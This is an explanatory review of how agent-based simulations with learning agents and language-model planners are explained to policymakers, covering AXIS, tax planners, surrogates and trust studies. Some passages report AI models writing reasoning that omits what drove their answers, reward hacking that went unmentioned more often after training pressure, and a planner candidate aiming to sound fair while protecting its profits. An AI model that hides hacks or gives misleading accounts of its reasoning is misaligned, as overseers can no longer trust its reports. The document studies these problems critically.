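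In one scenario, DeepSeek-V3 tested what would happen if the car stayed in its lane, and the car had to slow down a lot because a neighbouring vehicle was merging. When the neighbour did not merge, the car drove on smoothly without changing lanes. The model concluded that the car had changed lanes to avoid the neighbour. The queries use named manoeuvres, such as a lane change, because a language model cannot easily interpret long lists of steering and acceleration values.

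The test had ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. In two of them another driver behaved irrationally, and in three some vehicles were hidden from view. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against one the researchers had written. It also read each explanation and then picked the car's goal and next action from four options. The table shows the scores without and with access to the simulator.

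| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models with AXIS, but the comparison gave AXIS an advantage. Models using it usually produced several drafts, about five on average, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported the one the judge rated highest for correctness and general quality. Models without the simulator do not seem to have had several attempts.

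The predictions are a fairer test because they played no part in choosing the drafts, but their results are mixed. Goal prediction improved for four of the five models, while action prediction got worse for three. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of actions, so explanations written without the simulator were often no help. The percentages for the five models are consistent with a total of 22 questions, so DeepSeek-V3's fall from 59 to 45 per cent would be a difference of only three questions.

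The judge's general quality ratings fell for three of the models, partly because the explanations left out exact times and distances. People may not want those details, and Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with human participants.

AXIS needs only a simulator that can override an agent's actions, so researchers could in principle connect it to an epidemic ABM. The task would be harder there. The vehicles in the test followed planning algorithms that search through possible moves, so the study did not test explanations of a neural network trained by RL. An analyst also learns much more from removing one of five vehicles than from removing one of 1,000 residents. Llama sometimes removed an irrelevant vehicle in a late round and then based its whole explanation on the result, and a town has far more irrelevant things to remove.

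Re-running the simulation is still an advance on letting a language model guess. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that copied a policy into a decision tree and had GPT-4 put the relevant branch into words. The 32 participants in the study preferred these explanations of a simulated rescue team to ones made from templates, and liked them at least as much as explanations written by a human expert. But if a user asked what the team would have done in a different situation, GPT-4 answered from the text it already had, without a new run of the simulation.

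### Planners that write their own reasons

A language model can also be the planner and write down a reason for each decision. Wu, Peng and colleagues suggest in *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) that the reasoning abilities of language models can make ABMs more interpretable. Karten, Li and colleagues go further in *LLM Economist* (2025) and write that language models can match deep RL "while remaining interpretable".

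In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano play the mayor of a city of one million. A compartmental model simulated the epidemic, so the city had no individual residents. Each week, the prompt gave the recent number of cases, the current level of restrictions and the figures for up to five past weeks. A program chose these weeks at random, favouring recent ones. GPT-5 nano returned a shutdown level from 0 to 100 per cent, two forecasts and a reason of one or two sentences.

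In week 6, after a single reported case, the model kept the city open. It wrote that there was no clear surge and that even a small shutdown would have an unnecessary economic cost. A minister could repeat this answer at a press conference. It also closely follows the prompt's instruction that the mayor keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions.

The mayor usually tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. Adding a paragraph on how epidemics grow and how people respond to them reduced total cases over the year by about a third. In the version where residents did not become more cautious on their own, averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model increased cases by about a third without the paragraph, but halved them with it.

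The economic planners do work in ABMs. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, language models play 100 workers with individual biographies, and another language model, the planner, sets their income tax rates. In one test with the seven US tax brackets, the planner raised social welfare 93 per cent above its level under the actual US rates. The researchers also tried variations on the planner's solution and found a schedule that raised welfare 114 per cent above that level. However, none of these comparisons includes a planner trained by deep RL, so they don't show that language models can match one. The researchers also did not test whether people could use the planner's reasoning to understand its taxes.

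*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that sets seven tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months and gives no reasons for them. Its prompt contains a request for seven numbers and the instruction "Keep the thinking process to yourself." In the later months, the planner achieved a better combination of equality and productivity than the US federal rates, no taxes, or a schedule based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's theory of optimal taxation.

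In one respect, TaxAgent is harder to explain than a planner trained by RL. The designers of an RL planner have to write down a reward, so a minister can see how the reward weighs hospital overcrowding against restrictions. TaxAgent's prompt contains past levels of equality and productivity and an instruction to build the society the model considers best, but no guidance on how to balance the two. Wang and colleagues had to infer from the results that the planner prioritized equality.

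### Did the written reason cause the decision?

When Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan averaged the decisions of ten copies of the mayor, they saved the written reason from only one copy, so the saved reason may not explain the averaged decision. If nine copies chose a 40 per cent shutdown and one chose to keep the city open, the average would be a 36 per cent shutdown, but the saved reason could be an argument against any shutdown.

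With a single copy, the reason could have influenced the decision, because the prompt asks for the reason before the shutdown level. But GPT-5 nano can reason in hidden text before it answers, so it may have chosen the level before writing the reason.

The researchers also analysed what 1,920 decisions in each version of the simulation depended on. The previous week's shutdown level was the strongest predictor. In the version without voluntary caution, 1,000 more cases in the latest figures were associated with restrictions about 7 percentage points tighter, and 1,000 more cases in the weeks the mayor remembered with restrictions about 7 points looser. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that the mayor adapts to high case numbers. Since the two effects almost cancel out, it could also be responding to the trend, tightening restrictions when cases are higher than in the weeks it remembers. A reason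 based only on the current number of cases would leave out both the trend and the influence of last week's decision.

To test whether these correlations are causal, a researcher could take the prompt from one week, change only the remembered weeks, and run the model many times. If the shutdown level changed while the written reasons still mentioned only current cases, the reasons would be incomplete. Pairing seeds would help less than usual here, because OpenAI's interface does not let researchers fix the randomness in GPT-5 nano's answers. A seed fixes only the course of the epidemic and the choice of memories.

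Karten and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on their planner's prompt, though to improve its performance rather than to check its reasons. The prompt lists the best tax schedule so far and has one sentence encouraging the planner to explore and another encouraging it to stick with what has worked. With both sentences, the planner reached 84.9 per cent of the best achievable welfare. It reached 77.9 per cent without the sentence about exploring and 63.0 per cent without the sentence about sticking with what has worked. Much of the planner's success therefore comes from returning to schedules that scored well before. It could write a convincing economic argument for a tax rate that it had chosen mainly because an earlier schedule with that rate scored well.

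Written reasoning can also reveal motives that have little to do with the public good. In another of Karten and colleagues' experiments, the workers elect the planner, and each candidate publishes its reasoning and a tax schedule before the vote. One candidate wrote that its plan would win over business founders and protect its own profits while "sounding fair to the median voter". That statement was unusually frank, but it shows that a language model can plan how it will sound to an audience.

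More direct evidence comes from outside policy simulations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. In the rest, the written reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

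Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable account of what it does. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts the designers did not intend) became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without this pressure, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before.

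A ministry could easily make the same mistake. If it trained a planner to write reasons that lawyers and voters found acceptable, the reasons might improve while the decisions stayed the same or got worse. It would be safer to train the planner only on the results of its decisions, not on its written reasons.

At the start of Google's run, the model mentioned almost nine out of ten of its hacks in its written reasoning. An official who read that reasoning would have caught most of them, more than by inspecting a neural network's weights. The evidence contradicts the claim that language models solve the black-box problem, but it supports using their written reasons as leads to check in the simulator.

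A ministry can also give the language model a smaller role. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) argues that a language model which sets measures directly is still a black box. In its ABM of an elderly-care facility with 30 agents, the language model only assesses the situation, and explicit formulas adjust the facility's policy. Over 200 simulated days, this did 11.7 per cent better than letting a language model set measures directly. The assessment could still be wrong or hard to explain, but an inspector who disagreed with it could put a different one into the formulas and calculate how the policy would have changed.

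## Explaining simulated people who learn

In PandemicSimulator, residents visit the hair salon because a line of code sends each adult there once a month. If the residents learned their behaviour by RL, no single line would explain the visit. Explaining learned behaviour involves two questions that are easy to confuse: why the simulated people act as they do, and whether real people would do the same.

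### Why modellers replace hand-written behaviour

*Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models* (Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues, 2020) argues for simulated people who learn their behaviour. Modellers usually write rules of thumb or fit a statistical model to past choices. The rules of thumb may never have been tested against data, and small changes to them can produce very different simulated societies. A statistical model assumes that people will go on behaving as they did before. Modellers can also simulate a person's thinking in detail, but several thought processes can lead to the same choices.

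With RL, the modeller specifies only what each simulated person can observe, do and value, and the behaviour is learned in training. Osoba and colleagues argue that the modeller therefore doesn't have to describe an internal decision process that is "often unidentifiable", meaning that data on people's choices can't show which process produced them.

They add the condition that the modeller must know what real people value and be able to write it as a reward. The right reward is also hard to identify. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything. RL therefore moves the problem from the decision process to the reward. This is still progress when the reward is fairly clear, as with a firm's profit.

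### A learned rule small enough to write out

Osoba and colleagues first tested RL in the minority game, in which every player picks 0 or 1 each round and the less popular choice wins. Of the 301 players, 300 followed the standard hand-written behaviour. Each had two random strategies that gave a choice for every possible pair of recent results, and used whichever would have won more often so far. The remaining player was a small neural network that received the last three results.

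The winning choice followed the repeating pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Every possible run of three results occurs exactly once in this cycle, so the last three results are enough to predict the next one. The network learned to win every round, so its policy must match the second column below. The third column shows what would win if the labels 0 and 1 were swapped.

| Last three results | Next winner | Next winner with labels swapped |
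|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same policy would lose half the time if the labels were swapped. Osoba and colleagues found this weakness when they tested a trained player against 100 new populations. Training against a different population each time did not fix it, because three results are not enough to identify the kind of population the player is facing. Osoba and colleagues report that a player needs six results. The two cycles in the table support this, since both contain the run 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, followed by different winners, but they have no run of six in common.

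The table describes the player's behaviour completely, but the rule "after 1, 1, 0, choose 0" makes sense only because of what the other 300 players do. Learned behaviour in larger models also makes sense only because of what the other agents do, and in those models nobody can write out the table.

### A better score can mean less realistic people

The second test used an ABM of influenza with about 10,000 residents, who represent the population of Portland, Oregon. In the full hand-written version, the probability that a resident gets vaccinated in a given year is

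$$p = aE + bD + cF.$$

Here $E$ reflects the resident's and their social contacts' past experience of flu and vaccination, $D$ is the influence of health workers' advice, and $F$ covers fixed factors such as cost. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ add up to one. If vaccination falls, a modeller can see which term is responsible. For the experiment, Osoba and colleagues kept only the first term.

They then replaced one resident with an RL system that observed the previous year's flu outcomes and health workers' recommendations, and earned a reward for each season without flu. Over 100 seasons, it avoided flu a couple of percentage points more often than the hand-written behaviour. When several residents or players learned at once, training improved their results, but comparisons with hand-written behaviour were less clear.

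The reward, as the researchers describe it, subtracts nothing for getting vaccinated. If the vaccine works at all, the simplest way to earn a high reward is to get vaccinated every year. Many real people don't, for reasons that are in the full formula but not in the reward. A higher score could therefore mean that the simulated residents who learn are less like real people. The researchers had survey data on how people's vaccination behaviour changes with experience. Comparing the learned choices with that data would test realism better than comparing scores.

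### Firms that split into groups

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of behaviour within a simulated economy of 1,000 workers and 100 firms that make consumer goods. An ordinary firm raises its price if it sells out while charging less than the market average. It lowers its price if it has goods left over while charging at least the average. In the other two cases, it keeps its price and adjusts production. If prices rise, the modeller can use this rule to explain why.

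The researchers replaced up to 20 firms with ones that learned by RL to maximise profit, using versions of the same two observations. Three strategies emerged, and which was most profitable depended on how many prices each customer compared and how many other firms were learning. When each firm had its own policy, the firms divided into groups with different strategies without communicating. This division increased their market power and profits. The researchers had not programmed it and discovered it only by studying the trained firms.

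Each learning firm stores its values in a table with two inputs, not in a neural network, and anyone could print that table as a map. The map would show what the firm does in every situation, but not why its competitors ended up with different maps. The maps differ because of how the firms adapted to one another during training.

### Learning a trade and a way to avoid tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), a study of taxation, is the best-known example. Four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on their skill. Workers value coins and dislike labour. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets. The simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

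The workers learned to specialise. Those with little building skill gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built. All the workers share one neural network, so the differences come from what each one observes and remembers. Zheng and colleagues found that building skill strongly shaped behaviour and that gathering skill had no effect on it, which satisfactorily explains why the workers specialise. An analyst could confirm the finding by changing one worker's building skill and leaving everything else alone.

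High earners also learned to earn a lot in some years and little in others, which reduced their tax. Zheng and colleagues detected this by comparing the tax each worker paid with the tax on the same total income spread evenly. The following example uses invented rates to show when uneven earnings reduce tax for someone who earns 200 coins over two years.

| Tax schedule | Tax on 100 coins each year | Tax on 0 coins, then 200 |
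|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 100 coins, 10% above | 80 | 50 |
| 10% up to 100 coins, 40% above | 20 | 50 |

Concentrating income in one year reduces a worker's tax only if the tax rate falls as income rises. This would explain why Zheng and colleagues did not observe the behaviour under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income. In the four-worker economy, their planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on income between 160 and 510 coins, which gave high earners a reason to concentrate their income. The planner's schedule still raised more revenue than the others.

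### A tax schedule depends on the responses to it

In the same economy, the planner improved the product of equality and productivity by more than 12 per cent over a schedule based on Saez's theory. Zheng and colleagues write that these economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the planner's schedules. That seems too pessimistic, because they explain part of one of the schedules themselves.

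When the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins rises, the two least skilled workers earn less, although neither earns enough to pay that rate. The most skilled builder responds to the higher rate by buying less wood and stone, which lowers the price of materials and the earnings of the workers who sell them. A low rate on high incomes may therefore help the poorest workers, but an analyst can discover this only by studying how the builder responds, because neither the planner's network nor its reward describes that response.

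Overlooking such links also leads to bad taxes. Saez's formula requires an elasticity, the percentage by which income falls when the share that people keep of an extra coin falls by 1 per cent. A standard statistical estimate from the simulation gave about 0.87, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues consider trade between workers a key reason for the gap. To see how much it matters, take the simpler case of a flat tax meant only to raise as much revenue as possible. With elasticity $e$, the best rate is

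$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+e},$$

which is 53 per cent for an elasticity of 0.87 and 25 per cent for an elasticity of 3.

Learned responses also complicate re-running a simulation with a different decision. An analyst who changes a tax rate has to decide whether to keep the workers' trained policies or retrain them. Keeping the policies shows how the workers react at first, since they observe the current rates and trained under many random ones. Retraining shows what happens once they have had time to find new ways to avoid the tax. A minister who asks what a higher rate would do needs to know which of these the answer describes.

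### More than one way to settle

A society of learners may settle into one of several Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned social and economic policies, gives the example of a shared resource such as a fishery, where everyone might show restraint or everyone might overfish.

Suppose two fishers earn 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both overfish. If only one holds back, that one earns 0 and the other earns 2. Both holding back and both overfishing are equilibria. The planner then introduces a fine of 1.5 for overfishing. If both were overfishing, each now does better by holding back, and they end up with 3 each. If both were already holding back, the fine changes nothing. "The fine prevents overfishing" is therefore a correct explanation only for the population that was overfishing before, although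 the fishers, the lake and the fine are the same in both cases.

Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a range of quite different outcomes in a simulated economy with 100 workers, 10 firms and a planner when the firms could export. They note that the outcome may depend on how the economy works, the starting conditions, the learning algorithm and the kind of model that represents each policy. An explanation that depends on the last two is partly about the software, because they are not features of an economy.

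The same thing happens in mean field games, which treat the population as a continuous mass rather than as individual agents. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) describes a game with at least three equilibria, in which one algorithm reached different ones from different starting points.

Zheng and colleagues' results are more reassuring. The median distance between two tax schedules was 0.15 for training runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings. This measure compares only tax rates, so the workers could still have behaved differently under similar rates. The consistency also may not hold elsewhere, since Sharma's training runs in TaxAI appeared to settle into different tax regimes depending on the seed.

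The simulated people may not have reached an equilibrium. Rawat warns that RL can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. To check, a researcher can freeze everyone else's behaviour, retrain one agent and measure how much it gains, as Curry and colleagues did for each type of agent. *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024) uses a training method based on this idea, which keeps a collection of policies for each agent, finds an equilibrium among them, trains new policies that do better against it, and repeats. In a test with households that differed in skills and in their taste for work, agents trained this way could gain less by switching policies than agents trained independently. If a worker could still gain a lot by switching, its behaviour may just reflect unfinished learning, in which case it would be wrong to explain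 that behaviour by the worker's economic interests.

### Explaining the whole simulation with a surrogate

Researchers can also explain how the simulation as a whole responds to its settings. They do this with a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to reproduce the simulation's inputs and outputs:

1. Choose the settings to vary and a range for each.
2. Pick combinations that cover those ranges evenly.
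3. Run the ABM several times for each combination, because chance affects the results.
4. Fit a simpler model that predicts the outcome from the settings.
5. Test it on combinations it has not received before.
6. Use it to calculate how much each setting contributes to the outcome, for example with Shapley values.

The last step can take thousands of predictions, which is why the analyst uses the fast surrogate instead of the ABM.

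Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, applied this to Schelling's model of segregation. They varied the number of groups, the share of occupied cells, the size of the grid, how far residents look, and the share of unlike neighbours they accept. They call the last setting the intolerance threshold, although by their definition a higher value means more tolerance. They ran each of 200 combinations five times, which took about a day and a half.

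They recorded whether everyone stopped moving within 1,000 steps and a measure they call sparsity, which is the average over all residents of

$$\frac{\text{unlike neighbours} + \text{empty neighbouring cells}}{\text{like neighbours} + 1}.$$

The researchers trained 16 kinds of surrogate on 50 of the combinations and tested them on the other 150. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predictions of whether residents settled depended mainly on the intolerance threshold, and predictions of sparsity depended mainly on how full the grid was.

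The result for sparsity is weaker evidence about segregation than it seems, because the measure counts empty cells the same way as unlike neighbours. A resident with two like neighbours and six empty cells scores $6/3 = 2$, the same as one with two like neighbours and six unlike ones. Emptying the grid therefore changes the measure directly, whether or not anyone segregates.

Other surrogates gave different explanations. One that predicts by averaging the most similar runs made most settings look important. It was also the least accurate for sparsity, with a typical error of 11.75. The best surrogate's error was 4.31, still more than half the average sparsity of about 7.6. Saves and colleagues conclude that most of their explanations describe the surrogate rather than Schelling's model.

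Surrogates with similar predictions also tended to give similar explanations. An analyst can therefore have more confidence in an explanation that several accurate surrogates of different kinds produce. But all 16 surrogates learned from the same 50 combinations, so they could make the same mistake.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on ABMs and engineering simulations, reaches a similar conclusion. An explanation from a surrogate holds only where the surrogate is accurate, and it depends on which input combinations the researchers sampled. Equally accurate surrogates can also differ in substance. The survey recommends returning to the original simulation where necessary. This is easy with Schelling's model, since a run takes between three seconds and half an hour.

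### What a surrogate leaves out

Even a perfect surrogate explains only how the system responds. It can show that residents settle more often when they accept more unlike neighbours, but not why a particular household moved at step 12. In Schelling's model, an analyst can find the reason in the hand-written rule. The household moved because five of its eight neighbours were unlike it, and it accepts at most a third being unlike. If the households had learned by RL, the analyst would have to examine that household's own policy with the methods used for planners, such as changing one input at a time or copying the policy into a decision tree.

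Learning also increases the computation needed to build the surrogate. A new setting can change what the residents would learn, so each of the 1,000 runs requires retraining them. If the analyst skips the retraining, the surrogate represents people who never adapt to their new circumstances. Saves and colleagues mention one application of their workflow to simulated markets in which the agents learn by RL, so the combination is at least possible.

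### Growing a pattern does not prove its mechanism

Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, argued in 1999 that explaining a social pattern requires reproducing it in a simulation of individuals' behaviour. He added that this is not sufficient, because different behaviour can produce the same pattern. For example, Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences for similar neighbours can segregate a city, but discrimination by landlords or differences in income could produce a similar pattern. A law against discrimination by landlords would do little if residents' preferences had caused the segregation.

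Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, propose a way to test mechanisms inside a simulation whose agents are language models, not RL systems. They add one behavioural rule at a time, compare the result with a matched run that lacks the rule, and then check the record of what the agents did. Of 23 rules in four simulated settings, 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction. In a setting meant to show cooperation spreading from person to person, some effects on contributions appeared in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion did not cause them.

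The same approach would work for the AI Economist. If high earners shift their income because tax rates fall at the top, they should stop under a flat tax, which takes the same amount however they spread their earnings. A researcher could test this by retraining the simulated workers under a flat tax.

Such tests still concern only simulated people. Zheng and colleagues adjusted skills and labour costs until incomes roughly matched the 2018 US distribution, but many different economies could produce that distribution. They write that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. In their paper on *EconGym*, a newer economic simulator, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the wood-and-stone economy is far simpler than the real world, so policies learned in it transfer poorly.

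We need evidence about real people to know whether they would behave in the same way. Some do shift income to avoid tax. The economist Austan Goolsbee showed in 2000 that US executives had cashed in stock options before a tax rise in 1993. But those executives were highly paid and were responding to a single change. The simulated workers had also learned from about a billion samples of experience, whereas most taxpayers file one return a year.

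In a 2020 version of the tax study, Zheng and colleagues also paid people online to play a simplified form of the game. With human players, a tax schedule from the planner balanced equality and productivity only about as well as Saez's. The simplified game may account for some of the difference from the simulation, but the planner's advantage there on this measure may also have depended on workers who respond to taxes as trained networks do.

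## What makes policymakers trust a learned policy

Researchers often assume that a good explanation helps officials decide whether to act on a planner's advice because it builds trust. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness means how well the system would serve someone who relied on it. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, notes that people who under-trust a system may rely on it too little, while people who over-trust it may comply too readily. Calibrated trust avoids both errors because it rises and falls with the system's reliability.

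Officials have to trust the planner enough to adopt a measure, while the public has to trust the government enough to follow it.

### Measuring trust

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked Dutch police officers how much they trusted that an AI system had used the correct information, used all the relevant information, assessed the situation honestly and given a correct recommendation. They also asked directly about trust in the recommendation. Officers answered all five questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

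Researchers can also record whether people follow the advice. In the police study, reported trust predicted this only weakly, with each extra point raising the odds of following the advice by about 28 per cent (95 per cent interval, 1 to 62 per cent).

To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers need to give people both right and wrong advice. Suppose an official chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and the planner recommends the correct one with probability $q$. If the official follows right advice with probability $f_R$ and wrong advice with probability $f_W$, the share of correct decisions is

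$$q f_R + (1-q)(1-f_W).$$

In this invented example, an explanation raises $f_R$ from 80 to 95 per cent and $f_W$ from 60 to 75 per cent.

| How often the planner is right | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 81% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 52% | 46% |

The explanation makes the official more willing to follow any advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Whether this helps or does harm depends on how often the advice is right, and nobody knows how often a learned lockdown policy would be right outside its simulator. Officials agreeing more often with the policy is therefore not, on its own, evidence that an explanation works.

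### Police officers and civil servants

In the police study, 124 participants completed a total of 294 scenarios. In each one, they had to help close off the area around a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and a mock AI system recommended one of two locations. Selten and colleagues randomly varied whether the recommendation matched what officers would normally expect and whether it came with a short explanation, for example that robbers often flee by the highway. The table gives the average trust scores.

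| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' expectations | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against them | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Matching expectations raised trust by an estimated 0.38 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.62. The estimate for explanations was 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.40, so the study found no clear effect, though a modest one is possible.

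Selten and colleagues interpret the first result as confirmation bias. But the scenarios had no correct answer, and an experienced officer may be right to doubt a surprising recommendation. Either way, the result is a problem for learned policies, which are most useful when their advice is unexpected.

Officials' reactions may also depend on recent events. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports an experiment with 1,345 civil servants, run shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system. The civil servants did not follow advice more readily when it fitted stereotypes about a group, although participants in an earlier experiment had. The researchers attribute this difference to greater awareness of discrimination after the scandal. The civil servants also did not defer to an algorithm more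 than to a human expert.

### PolicyExplainer

The experiments with police and civil servants did not involve RL, but *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of RL policies with a tool called PolicyExplainer. The tool copies a policy into a decision tree and draws the tree's conditions as coloured paths. Users can ask why the policy took an action, why it did not take a different one, and when it generally takes that action.

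Ten computer science graduate students, none of them experts in RL, used PolicyExplainer to examine a simulated taxi driver. They also read text explanations of the same driver from an earlier system. When asked whether the explanations had increased their trust, all ten gave PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7. The median rating for the text explanations was 3, a statistically significant difference ($U = 2$, $p < 0.005$). When each PolicyExplainer rating is compared with each text rating, PolicyExplainer's is higher in 96 of the 100 pairs and equal in the other four.

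That is a huge effect, but the comparison was weak. Some participants found the text so long and hard to follow that they gave up, and the study had no version without explanations. Everyone also examined the same taxi policy, so the ratings can't show whether participants would have trusted a bad policy less. The later study of people reading a Ms. Pac-Man tree has the same limitation.

Another part of the study suggests that participants' trust might not have matched the quality of the policy. A simulated robot could carry two boxes but always delivered them one at a time, which takes an extra trip. PolicyExplainer showed that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. Mishra and colleagues report that the explanations helped participants understand the robot's reasoning. But the explanation described the robot's behavior without justifying it, so someone with calibrated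 trust should have become less confident that the robot was efficient.

Three HIV researchers also tried the tool on a policy that recommends drug treatments and found it easy to use. One suggested replacing the Q-values with confidence values, which would better help an official decide how much to rely on the advice.

### When explanations increase agreement with wrong advice

Research on other kinds of AI shows that explanations can make people too willing to agree with a system. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from law-school admission tests with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

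Readable models can have a similar problem. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also in 2021, asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. A minister who can trace every branch of a decision tree for lockdowns might likewise overlook that the tree was not meant for today's situation.

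Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. They followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. This would explain much of the disagreement between studies, because many explanations give people more to read without making mistakes easier to find.

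Another reason to prefer explanations that identify a planner's assumptions about a lockdown is that an official can check an assumption, such as that people will keep complying, against surveys or movement data.

Experience helps too. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022) compared people who made government decisions without an algorithm, with explicit business rules, or with machine learning. Explanations combined with experience helped people detect incorrect suggestions, but even experienced participants missed some. An official who has lived through only one pandemic has little such experience to draw on.

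People may also avoid an explanation that would make a profitable decision uncomfortable. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders, using an AI system that predicted the risk of default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance weakened when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. A government might have a similar reason not to ask why a planner keeps poorer districts closed for longer.

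None of these experiments gave officials a learned policy from an ABM. Their participants were mostly students, online volunteers or front-line staff rather than people who set national measures. A survey experiment registered as *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (2025) involves Italian policymakers, but it concerns AI's general role in evidence-based policymaking.

### How emergency planners came to trust a simulation

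*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) gives the most detailed account of policymakers learning to trust an agent-based simulation, though it involves neither RL nor explanations of a neural network. Li, Das and Shirado worked with a university's emergency preparedness team from May 2024 to August 2025, and five team members took part in most of the work. Language models determined what the simulated people did and generated their messages, while ordinary rules controlled how they moved.

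| Version | Simulated people | Planners' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours online during a lockdown | 100 | Sceptical, because they could not check it |
| Graduation in a simplified stadium | 500 | Pointed out missing details |
| Graduation with realistic seating and aisles | 3,000 | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| Graduation with families included | About 13,000 | Judged that it matched a normal ceremony |

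The planners cared about online rumours, but much of the evidence from past emergencies was in private channels they could not see. But they knew what a normal graduation looked like, because one happens every year. In May 2025 the researchers watched the real ceremony with the planners. People took about 20 minutes to leave, as they did in the simulation, and one planner said this "gives us some baseline trust".

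The planners then became willing to discuss emergencies that nobody had observed. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner reduced by 23 per cent the time it took for 80 per cent of people to leave. One planner proposed another exit behind the stage, but it helped less in the simulation, so the team dropped the idea. Li and colleagues call this extension of trust from familiar scenarios to new ones a "trust bootstrap".

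The team changed its procedures by training volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and by introducing different evacuation procedures for different emergencies. The new exit went to a formal feasibility review. Authority mattered as well as trust, because the police take charge during a bomb threat and the team could not change police procedures.

Trust also exceeded what the evidence supported at one point. The team used the third version in volunteer training before the May ceremony, although it left out families and friends, who made up more than half of the people there and caused the worst congestion. One planner had also used that version to work out where volunteers should stand. When the researchers tested different positions in the final version, the changes made little difference to the evacuation time.

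### Why success on a routine case may not carry over

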